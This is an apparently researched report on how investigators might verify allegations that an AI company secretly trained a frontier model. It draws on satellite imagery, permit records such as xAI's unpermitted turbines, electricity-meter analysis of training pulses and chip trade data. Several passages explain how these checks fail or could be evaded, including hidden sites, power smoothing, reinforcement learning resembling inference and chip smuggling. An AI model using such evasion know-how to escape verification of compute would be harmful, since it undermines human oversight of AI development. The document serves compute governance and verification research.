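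The estimate also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook the cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, which remove heat by letting water evaporate. The model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for their size. The figure was absurd enough for them to notice the mistake, but they might well have published one that was only 50 percent too high.

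The model can't be used on some buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The researchers expect such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. For now, a building can hold a large amount of AI computing without obvious cooling fans, the most recognizable sign of it, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

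### How much of the world's computing is in view?

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the calculation relies on a separate estimate of how many AI chips companies have sold. In September, the estimate was 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

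The researchers have limited time and mostly pick the largest sites, so the half of the world's capacity that they don't cover shouldn't be described as hidden. They generally leave out data centers that opened before 2024, and they acknowledge that there are many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of computing. Many of the missing sites are probably well known locally. Because of these gaps, an investigator who can't find an alleged site in the database has learned very little.

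The best public evidence of the size at which a determined search starts to miss data centers is a test by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize them in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce AI agreements, reports that the program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

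The reason seems to be the cooling equipment. Large cooling towers only make economic sense above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts, and a small building rarely has one. A 10-megawatt data center fits in about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American government figures showing that 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 3 percent of smaller ones. A cluster of towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. Further down the scale, the equipment becomes commonplace:

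| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings | 146 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 4 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings | 40 years |

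The times assume 8-bit operations and 40 percent utilization. They suggest that sites too small for satellites to find are also too small to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a useful time. But the margin isn't large. If better algorithms cut the computation needed sixfold, 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish in about 25 days, and 1,000 could finish in eight months.

The 10-megawatt line has two limitations. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A high detection rate also doesn't show how many other buildings a program would wrongly flag. If a program searched 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would produce 1,000 false alarms. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. If the program also flagged all of those,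 roughly two-fifths to three-quarters of its alarms would be false, and someone would have to examine every alarm.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, and they say that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. The cluster in the example run is at the top of that range, so a satellite search that found nothing wouldn't refute an allegation that a company trained a model at an undeclared site. It would make the allegation less likely, particularly if the company would have needed American building permits.

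### Gas turbines in Memphis

The best-documented case of outsiders checking a frontier AI company's site against its permits concerns electricity generation. In June 2024 the Chamber of Commerce in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build the "world's largest supercomputer" there. The site, later called Colossus 1, would train xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI soon began installing gas turbines to power the site, and nearby residents noticed them.

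The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a dated account of what followed. The center, a legal nonprofit, is a party to the dispute because it represents groups opposed to the turbines. On August 1, 2024, the center asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits covering the site, and the department found none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

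Aerial photographs taken for the center on April 9, 2025, showed 35 turbines at the site. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, responded that only 15 were running. Ordinary photographs couldn't settle this, because a turbine looks much the same on or off. So on April 24 the center commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, which records heat, and the images showed more than 30 turbines operating.

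Floodlight, an environmental news organization, reported in *'A different set of rules'* that county officials maintained the turbines didn't need a permit, despite longstanding federal policy that they do. On July 2 the county approved a permit for 15. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 still there, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). By October 19 the Federation of American Scientists' count of turbines visible from space had fallen to 12.

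The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, which doesn't fit the county finding no permits that August or the company applying the following January. The law center's version is more convincing because it gives dates and relies on the county's own reply. Floodlight also describes the turbines as unpermitted.

In August 2024 the permit file was empty, although turbines were already on the site. In April 2025 the only application covered fewer than half of the turbines there. A missing permit is therefore weak evidence that equipment doesn't exist, even in a country with fairly open records.

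The pattern repeated across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI was building a power plant for its next data center, Colossus 2. Neighbors complained of turbine noise in November 2025. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* presents thermal drone footage that its journalists took in late January 2026, showing unpermitted turbines running. The plant had 27 turbines in February and then 33, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a statement by lawyers suing the company. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March.

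In Memphis, outsiders refuted a specific public statement within about two weeks, using evidence they could lawfully collect from the air. They could do so because the dispute was about how many machines were running outdoors. A hot turbine shows only that the site is producing electricity, and xAI had never hidden that it trained Grok there.

### Measuring Huawei's data center at Horinger

Investigators have less paperwork in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI measured a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Epoch AI's database entry for the campus, *Huawei Horinger*, lists mainly satellite images, company disclosures and estimates of which chips were available. It includes no regulatory filings, whereas the entry for Google's Omaha site does. The researchers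 did have a construction notice from the local government.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor has no cooling equipment that the researchers could make out. The roofs in the south and west zones are crowded with cooling equipment. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as servers in an average data center, so the researchers concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left them out of their power estimate. From the cooling equipment on the four remaining finished buildings, they estimated 286 megawatts of IT power at full capacity.

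The researchers then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image shows water vapor over at least one cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts" around them, a sign that they were turning, because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Cars were parked outside one of the buildings. The researchers used this evidence to date the opening of the first building to June 2025, the second to May 2026 and the third to August 2026. The local government announced that the fourth had passed a completion check in September, and the researchers allowed three more months for installing servers.

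Epoch AI puts the IT power of the three operating buildings at 170 megawatts. This is lower than an estimate based on the cooling equipment alone, because the researchers assumed that only about 76 percent of the racks were occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone.

The number of chips is even less certain. Outsiders could not see the chips, so the researchers took their own estimates of Huawei's sales, assumed four months between sale and installation, and concluded that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s. The total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

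The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. The researchers could count the cooling towers, but an error in the occupancy rate, the type of chip or its real performance would make the final estimate wrong. Even at the lowest figure, the site would be a large AI data center. At 40 percent utilization, a site with 36,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days, and one with 141,000 would need about 10 days. The study is therefore good evidence that Huawei had the capacity for such a run at Horinger, though it gives only a rough idea of how long one would have taken.

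### Who uses the building, and for what?

Images and permits reveal much less about the second of the four claims, that a particular company uses the capacity. A permit may name only a holding company set up for the project. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the commercial data service Cleanview, gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belonged to Meta. The owner can often be identified eventually from the design of the buildings under construction, because companies reuse their designs, as Amazon did in Mississippi.

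The owner of a building may still rent the chips to someone else, often secretly. Even for Google's Omaha site, where the owner is certain, Epoch AI lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, the entry for another large site in Inner Mongolia, describes the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the Chinese company behind TikTok. That site has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, so analysts can estimate the size of a very large data center and still be unsure whose it is.

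The third claim, that the company used the capacity for training, is nearly impossible to establish from images and permits. Cooling equipment can distinguish buildings full of AI chips from ordinary data centers, as it did at Horinger, but Huawei's documents describe the servers there as designed for both training and inference. The Federation of American Scientists notes that once a site is finished, there may be little sign of activity except parked vehicles. Thermal images can add evidence only that the equipment is on. There is some reason to think that customers use the Bayin Ulanqab site for training, but it comes from a description by the operator, VNET, not from the images.

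Images are most useful for checking the fourth claim, about the particular run, when the insider has named a place and a date. Suppose someone alleged that Huawei had secretly trained a model at Horinger in January 2026 on 50,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that only one AI building was operating then, with about 19,000. Even if that estimate were as far off as the interval for the whole site allows, the true number would be around 33,000, so the allegation would be wrong about the place, the date or the size. If the insider had said September 2026, when the site had about 81,000, the images would be consistent with the allegation, but equally consistent with Huawei spending the month serving its cloud customers.

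## Can electricity use tell training from inference?

Satellite images can show that a data center's cooling fans are turning, but not what the chips inside are computing. Electricity use is more direct evidence of computation, because a chip uses far more power when calculating than when idle. Someone who could read the site's meter might hope to tell whether the chips were training a model or answering customers.

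Whether electricity use can distinguish training from inference depends mainly on how often the meter takes a reading. Utilities normally record a large customer's use every quarter-hour, hour or month, and training and busy inference can look much the same in these records. A meter that takes several readings a second might pick up the regular pulse in power draw that distinguishes training on many chips from ordinary inference.

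### How much electricity a site draws

A large training run keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data centers affect the power system, describes this as looking like a big, steady industrial load on an hourly chart. Inference depends on when people send requests, so its power draw rises and falls over the day and the week. If a site's draw drops by a third every night, it is probably serving customers.

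A steady draw is much weaker evidence of training. Demand falls less at night for a service with customers on several continents, and a company that is short of chips will fill the quiet hours with other work, such as testing models or generating training data. The equipment doesn't show whether a data center is used for training either. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 chips that the company can use for training or inference.

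A secret run at a known site would probably take over chips that were already doing something else, so the site's power use would change only by the difference between the two jobs. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), inference uses on average about half of the job's peak power, and training about nine-tenths. The example run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents could draw 83 megawatts at its peak on GB200s, so switching those chips from inference to training would add roughly 30 megawatts.

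That is 5 percent of the draw of a 600-megawatt campus. Hot weather could explain a good part of such a rise, since Meta budgets a tenth of its power for cooling and other mechanical equipment and sometimes needs more in summer. The researchers also chose the inference figure themselves and haven't checked it against measurements. A very busy service might leave almost no gap.

A month's total energy use doesn't help much in telling training from inference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that metered power alone puts only a loose limit on how much computation could have run.

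Even the number of chips at work is hard to estimate from a power figure. Meta planned its site around a limit of 960 watts per GB200, although the chip can draw 1,200, because more chips running slightly slower did more work in total. An outsider who divided the site's 150 megawatts by Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per GB200 would have estimated about 72,000 chips instead of 83,000.

### Smelters and cryptocurrency mines

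Many other businesses draw a large, constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, and conclude that the size of a load can't identify it as AI. A cryptocurrency mine is the most similar, because it is also a building full of computers running day and night.

The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 crypto mines in 21 states. The agency could establish the maximum power of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 megawatts, or about 102 megawatts each on average. (Koopmanschap and Barten give the same total for all 137.) With cooling, the example run would draw about 100 megawatts on GB200s, so in an hourly record it would look like an average American crypto mine.

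Two of the largest Bitcoin mines, each of which may need up to 500 megawatts, stand on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas. A site can therefore switch from one heavy industrial use to a completely different one, and someone who saw only its electricity use might not notice the change.

The agency found the mines through trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and the miners' replies to members of Congress, rather than through electricity records. It said a key difficulty was picking out mines among millions of electricity customers. It planned a compulsory survey to get better figures, but later discontinued the emergency data collection. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of the mines as something the federal government could do. If a federal agency has this much trouble finding mines that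 nobody is especially trying to hide, an outsider is unlikely to find a secret training run by searching for large electrical loads.

Cryptocurrency miners often cut their use when electricity prices peak, because electricity is their main operating cost. An AI company has less reason to do this, since its chips and buildings cost far more than its electricity and interrupting a training run leaves them idle. A load that disappears whenever power is expensive is therefore more likely to be a mine than an AI data center. But this test can't separate training from inference, because a company would be at least as reluctant to interrupt service to its customers.

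### A start or stop on a known date

Hourly records are more useful if the insider can say when the run began or ended. Mughees and colleagues report that idle chips draw 20 to 25 percent of their maximum power. If the chips for the example run had been idle until the alleged date, the site's draw would have jumped by roughly 50 megawatts when training began and fallen by as much when it finished.

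A match is weaker evidence if the site's draw often jumps anyway. Suppose the record contains 50 upward steps of about this size in a year, at random times. The chance that at least one falls within a three-day window around the alleged start is then about one in three. If there are only two such steps in a year, the chance is less than 2 percent. An investigator should therefore look at the whole year's record, not just the days that the insider named.

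Training is only one possible explanation for a match that is too close to be a coincidence. The company may have switched on newly installed chips, moved customers from another site or started a large batch of tests. The insider might have known about any of these and mistaken it for training.

Grid faults can also cause sudden stops. When a fault disturbs the voltage, data centers may switch to their own backup supplies within seconds. On July 22, 2026, a fault in Northern Virginia removed more than 3 gigawatts of data center load from the grid, according to Mughees and colleagues. The Texas grid operator identified 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which large computing loads dropped by more than 100 megawatts each. Investigators can usually check for this cause, because a grid fault tends to affect several sites at once and grid operators investigate it. A drop at only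 one site, on a day with no grid disturbance, is more likely to reflect a change in the computing itself.

The lack of a step in electricity use is weak evidence against the allegation. If the chips were already busy, the change might be too small to notice. Managers who wanted to keep the run secret would have had little reason to leave 100,000 chips idle beforehand.

### The pulse of a training run

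When many chips train a model together, their power use rises and falls within each second. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, attributes this to a repeating cycle of two steps. Each chip first works on its own share of the data, which takes a lot of power. All the chips then exchange their results so that they can adjust the model in the same way, and their power use falls while they wait for one another. Because the chips pause together, the dips add up across the whole data center.

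Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled this cycle mathematically in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study its effect on the grid. Based on published measurements, they used 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, with the computing phase taking 55 to 80 percent of each cycle and power dropping by about 30 percent between computing phases.

Engineers have worried about the size of these swings for some years. In 2024 Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 models could make its data center's power draw swing by tens of megawatts. Meta trained the largest model on 16,000 H100s, which would draw about 23 megawatts in total by Epoch AI's figures. A routine 30 percent dip would be only about 7 megawatts, so the biggest swings probably happened when nearly the whole cluster stopped or restarted.

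Other published figures differ a good deal. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for a new rack power supply, cites an 80 percent drop in an H100's power draw when it starts communicating. The size of the drop presumably depends on how much communication engineers manage to overlap with computation. Ardestani and colleagues attribute the power swings to the communication that isn't overlapped.

The speed of the cycles varies too. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025), a study of energy storage, shows a measured trace with about one cycle every 20 seconds. At the other extreme, Mughees and colleagues describe communication periods of 25 to 50 milliseconds, which would give 20 to 40 cycles a second.

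Some of this variation comes from cluster size. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 7.9 × 10^19 eight-bit operations a second. If each training cycle requires 4 × 10^19 operations, they would finish one in about half a second, while 16,000 would need just over three seconds. The same training job could therefore pulse about 2 times a second on the larger cluster and 0.3 times a second on the smaller one. An investigator who looks only for a pulse close to once a second could miss both.

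In ordinary inference, each group of chips handles its own requests, so the groups' power use doesn't rise and fall together. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference doesn't create electrical patterns like those of training. Individual servers' power use may still vary a lot, but the variations mostly cancel. If 10,000 servers each vary by 30 percent independently, their total varies by only 30/√10,000, or 0.3 percent, compared with the full 30 percent if they vary in step.

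### Finding the pulse in simulated power readings

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how well a single meter for a whole facility could detect this pulse. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated them, using Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference. The inference model has irregular token generation, occasional bursts when a new request arrives, and no fixed cycle. They then compared five-minute simulated recordings of a facility dominated by a large training run with recordings in which inference replaced that run.

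The difficulty is that a real pulse doesn't keep perfect time. One overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run, sometimes for hours. The researchers added this drift to their simulation, and they detected the pulse with a method that other scientists use to follow submarines by sound and to search for gravitational waves. It works in three steps:

1. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
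2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at every frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical level in that frame.
3. It looks for the path through the frames that best follows one strong, slowly changing frequency.

The score of a path is

score = (total strength along the path − total change in frequency) / number of frames.

Strength is measured on a logarithmic scale, and each change of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second subtracts one point from a path's score. A real pulse scores well because the path can follow it as it drifts. Random variation may be strong at one frequency in one frame and at another in the next, so a path following it has to jump between frequencies and loses points. In one example of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for reporting training.

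With this threshold, the detector wrongly reported a large training run in 1 percent of the recordings without one. It detected at least 96 percent of the runs, even when the pulse drifted widely. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent with no drift, but only 23 percent with moderate drift.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period, a site with no large training run would set off the detector about three times a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. The researchers also tried a stricter rule that combines the evidence from a whole day. It gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, which makes it much more useful to someone deciding whether to make an accusation.

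In the main simulation, the large run uses nine-tenths of the facility's AI power. A secret run at a big campus would probably use a much smaller share. The detector still found every run in tests with smaller shares, down to a fifth. The example run would use just over a fifth of the power at Anthropic's campus in Indiana, near the bottom of the tested range, and about a tenth at the Stargate site in Abilene, which is below that range.

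### Why ordinary records can't show it

In the simulation, the detector worked well at two to 20 readings a second, but at one reading a second it found only 33 percent of the runs.

The collapse happens because a meter needs at least two readings per cycle, roughly a high and a low, to detect the cycle. One reading a second is enough only for cycles that last two seconds or longer, and most training cycles in the model are shorter. A pulse of 0.9 cycles a second, read once a second, looks like a slow wave that repeats every ten seconds.

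Two readings a second were enough only because the simulated meter recorded faster pulses as slower ones. A meter that filters out fast variation, as good instruments often do, would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Averaging causes a similar problem. Many meters report the average power since the last reading, not the power at one instant. If a meter averages over exactly one second and the pulse repeats once a second, every reading covers one complete cycle, so the readings are all the same. The detector found 94 percent of runs when each reading averaged the power over half a second, but only 32 percent when it averaged over a full second, however often the readings came.

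A utility's quarter-hour record contains only the average power over 900 seconds, so no analysis can recover changes that happened within each second. If a training job draws 100 megawatts for two-thirds of each second and 70 megawatts for the rest, the record shows 90 megawatts. A factory with a constant load of 90 megawatts would produce the same record to within 10 kilowatts.

The company's own records may also be too coarse. Meta's power supplies average their readings over one second, and its monitoring system stores a value every few seconds. If an employee leaked these records, they would clearly show when a job started and stopped, but probably not the pulse.

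| Measurement | How often it takes a reading | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly electricity bill | Once a month | Total energy |
| Ordinary utility meter for a large customer | Every 15 to 60 minutes | Daily pattern, large starts and stops |
| Meta's records for each rack | One-second averages, stored every few seconds | Precise starts and stops |
| Fast meter for a whole facility | At least twice a second | The training pulse, in simulation |
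| Probe on one chip's power cable | Up to 10 million times a second | Separate stages of a training step |

Grid operators do have some faster instruments. Mughees and colleagues report that Dominion Energy, the utility in Northern Virginia, investigated an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second and traced it to a single data center campus. An instrument has to take about 30 readings a second to capture such an oscillation, far more than the detector needs. The oscillation probably came from the campus's power equipment interacting with the local grid, not from its computing. Still, the case makes it plausible that a grid operator could notice a training pulse without installing anything at the data center. Attributing the pulse to a company may be harder because, according to the review, operators generally can't tell which of several neighboring facilities is mainly responsible for an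 oscillation.

### Measuring a single chip

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports measurements from a current probe clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. These covered 17 openly available language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI activities, including sitting idle.

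The researchers used some of the recordings to build a classifier that decides first whether the chip is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97 percent of the time when tested on models that were not in those recordings. Training made up 510 of the 930 recordings, so a classifier that always answered "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

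This is strong evidence that training and inference differ physically, but someone reading a facility meter would look for a different sign, the change in power when chips wait for one another. A chip working alone has no others to wait for. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier seems to rely mainly on the end of each training step, when the chip updates the model's weights. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, which gives the current a distinctive pattern. Inference doesn't change the weights, so it has no such phase.

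The classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, but that still means about 39,000 readings a second. Power supplies would smooth the brief changes in each chip's current, and a meter for the whole site would measure them mixed with those of tens of thousands of other chips. The 97 percent result therefore can't be applied to a whole facility.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU. He used only examples of permitted work, namely inference and idling, to build a program that flags anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

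The approach depends on having reference recordings of all permitted work. When Kimpson left out recordings of idling, the program signaled an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. The program detects only that work is unfamiliar, so someone still has to find out what the work is.

Both studies used a single chip and need a probe inside the server, so they are mainly relevant to an inspector whom the company has agreed or been ordered to admit. Their results are still encouraging for that inspector. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had judged that recognizing a chip's work from measurements such as power was likely to be difficult if a government was determined to hide it. Deliberate disguise lowers the detection rate in the 2026 studies, but it usually also slows the work considerably or requires considerably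 more computing.

### What a regular pulse would prove

If a fast meter at a data center recorded a clear pulse of one cycle a second, that would show that the site's load has a regular cycle. Concluding from this that the site is training a model could still be a mistake.

Inference can also draw power in a regular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a company may run large batches of it with no customer waiting, for example to evaluate a model on thousands of questions. The chips then repeat similar calculations and data transfers in step, and power use may rise and fall as it does in training. The same can happen on servers that only process long prompts under a constant heavy load. Uptime Institute's statement that inference creates no similar patterns is therefore probably right for a chatbot serving the public but too strong for a research company's internal work.

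Equipment can also cause regular swings in power use. On a single A100, the researchers found that the chip's power management made power use rise and fall 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever the workload varied. They expect this to matter less in a large cluster, because the chips' controllers aren't synchronized.

Oscillations on the grid can also come from sources other than AI training. Mughees and colleagues report that a May 2026 alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause oscillations of this general kind. An investigator can easily tell a steelworks from a data center by sight, but must first trace the oscillation to its source.

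A more basic problem is that if the suspect is a large AI developer that openly trains models at the site, a training pulse is expected. The detector can find a pulse but can't identify which run produced it. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a site permitted to run smaller training jobs would also trigger it, and that estimating a run's size would require the energy measurements, which put only a loose limit on computation. The pulse therefore supports the third of the four claims, that the company used the capacity for training, but adds very little support for the fourth.

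A pulse in electricity use that lasted for weeks would be much stronger evidence if the company had said that the site only serves customers. The pulse would then contradict a specific statement, much as the thermal photographs in Memphis did. The company would have to explain it, and an auditor could check an explanation such as "we were running a large batch of evaluations" against the company's records.

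Nobody has yet tested the detector on a real facility. Ko and Zhu couldn't compare their model with detailed measurements because facility-scale data are proprietary, although they report that its output looks similar to public recordings. Meta has since published a chart showing pulses in a large training cluster's power use, so the effect is real. The false-alarm rate is less certain because it depends on the researchers' model of inference, which nobody has checked against a working service. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate would be higher than 1 percent.

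### Equipment that smooths the pulse

Power companies dislike the pulse. Ardestani and colleagues warn that large swings can endanger grid stability and damage the equipment that delivers power to the chips. AI companies therefore have a legitimate reason, unrelated to secrecy, to remove the signal that an investigator would need.

Meta used software to smooth out the power swings of training. During short pauses in training, the program gives the chips meaningless calculations to keep their power up. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200, and it reduces this load when it detects interference with the training work. In a test on a very large cluster, the training pulses disappeared completely from the power readings, while performance fell by less than 3 percent. The added calculations also use electricity, which makes estimates of useful computation based on energy use even less reliable.

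Other companies have also developed ways to smooth power swings. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software, chosen partly because Oracle could test it quickly on real training jobs. Nvidia's GB200 systems have built-in controls that limit how fast power can rise and keep it from falling too low. Oracle says the smoothing features in some of Nvidia's newer racks last only one or two years, depending on use. The *EasyRider* design stores energy in each rack and stretches millisecond changes in power to 30 seconds or more.

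Kimpson and colleagues tested only partial smoothing. When the equipment removed half of the pulse, detection barely declined. When it removed 90 percent or more near the pulse's own frequency, the detector found only about half of the runs. They didn't simulate complete smoothing, but they accept that it would erase the signal at the facility's meter. Meta's result suggests that this is already possible in practice.

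A meter placed between the chips and an energy store could still detect the pulse, because the store only hides it from the grid. Installing it would require access to the site, and perhaps to each rack. The meter also wouldn't help against software like Meta's, which changes how much power the chips themselves draw.

The lack of a pulse is therefore weak evidence that no training took place, at least at a modern site. A responsible operator would also smooth the power draw of an announced run, so smoothing doesn't suggest secrecy. But a company that pays for optional smoothing equipment probably expects to train at the site, because ordinary inference has little need for it.

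### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

The pulse in electricity use occurs when chips spend nearly all their time repeating one training step, as they do in pretraining but mostly don't in reinforcement learning.

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into producing the attempts to be scored, which Dean and Larsen count as internal inference. For a single programming problem, the model may write thousands of words of reasoning and code, run tests and try again. Some attempts finish quickly and others take a long time, so there is no reason to expect power use to rise and fall at regular intervals. The system updates the weights only after scoring the attempts, and that step resembles ordinary training.

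The company can produce attempts and update the model on the same chips in turn, or use a separate group of chips for each. Suppose it uses separate groups, with four-fifths of the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the example run producing attempts and one-fifth updating the model. The updating chips would draw about 17 megawatts on GB200s, so a 30 percent dip would be about 5 megawatts, or less than 1 percent of the load on a 600-megawatt campus. Pretraining on all of the chips would produce a dip of 25 megawatts, or about 4 percent. The four-fifths is only an illustration, since companies rarely publish the real division and it must vary with the task.

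None of the 2026 detection studies included reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues simulated pretraining, inference and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They gave fine-tuning a slower and deeper power cycle than pretraining, with 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second and a drop of about 80 percent. Their simulated fine-tuning goes straight from one update to the next, without the long periods in which a model in reinforcement learning writes its attempts. Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded only this continuous kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a probe on a chip that was updating weights would probably still detect the update, but a probe on a chip that only produced attempts would record inference, because that chip would in fact be running inference.

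This gap matters more as post-training takes up a larger share of training compute. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that pretraining had once accounted for 90 to 99 percent of that compute. It added that the compute used to teach models to reason had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up the majority. That growth can't have continued for long, because it would soon have required more compute than the companies have. Still, if an insider alleges that a company secretly made a model much stronger through post-training, the facility's power use might look like heavy customer demand for most of the run.

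The same difference could help show whether a company has started pretraining. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay pretraining its next frontier model left it free to continue post-training. Pretraining should produce the stronger and more regular pulse, so in principle a fast meter on the chips' side of any smoothing equipment is better suited to testing this promise than to finding secret training in general. But Anthropic could also keep pretraining small experimental models during the delay, which would produce a pulse too. To show that Anthropic had broken the promise, an investigator would need to establish how many chips were pulsing together and what model they were working on.

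## What do chip sales and deliveries reveal?

Training a frontier model requires a large number of AI chips, nearly all of which come from a few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, and that only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Each sale between the factory and the data center leaves a record. These records show roughly how many chips a big company owns, but provide very little evidence of what it has done with them.

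### From the factory to the data center

Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC to make them. It often sells them to a server maker such as Supermicro, which builds them into servers for the company that will own them. The owner installs the servers in a data center and may rent them to somebody else.

| Step | Record | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes the chip | Production records at TSMC and Nvidia | Total output |
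| Nvidia delivers it to a server maker | Nvidia's quarterly revenue | Roughly how many chips Nvidia has sold |
| The server maker sells the server | The server maker's accounts and invoices | Total sales, and the buyer's name if the invoice is available |
| The server crosses a border | Customs entries and sometimes an export license | Value, origin and destination |
| The owner installs it | The owner's capital spending, occasionally a chip count | Approximate size of the owner's fleet |

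Nvidia's revenue is the most useful of these records because the company publishes it every quarter. However, Epoch AI explains that Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The total therefore includes chips that haven't yet reached their final owners, and it doesn't identify those owners.

Customs records are unusually useful because two countries record the same shipment, so their figures can be compared. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for 80,000 to 107,000 chips, about as many as the example run would need. However, smugglers probably charge more than that, and the records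 list the value of the servers but not which chips were inside.

Investigators can also compare what a company ordered with what it installed. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia, and may have sent the rest to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records with trade and corporate data to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

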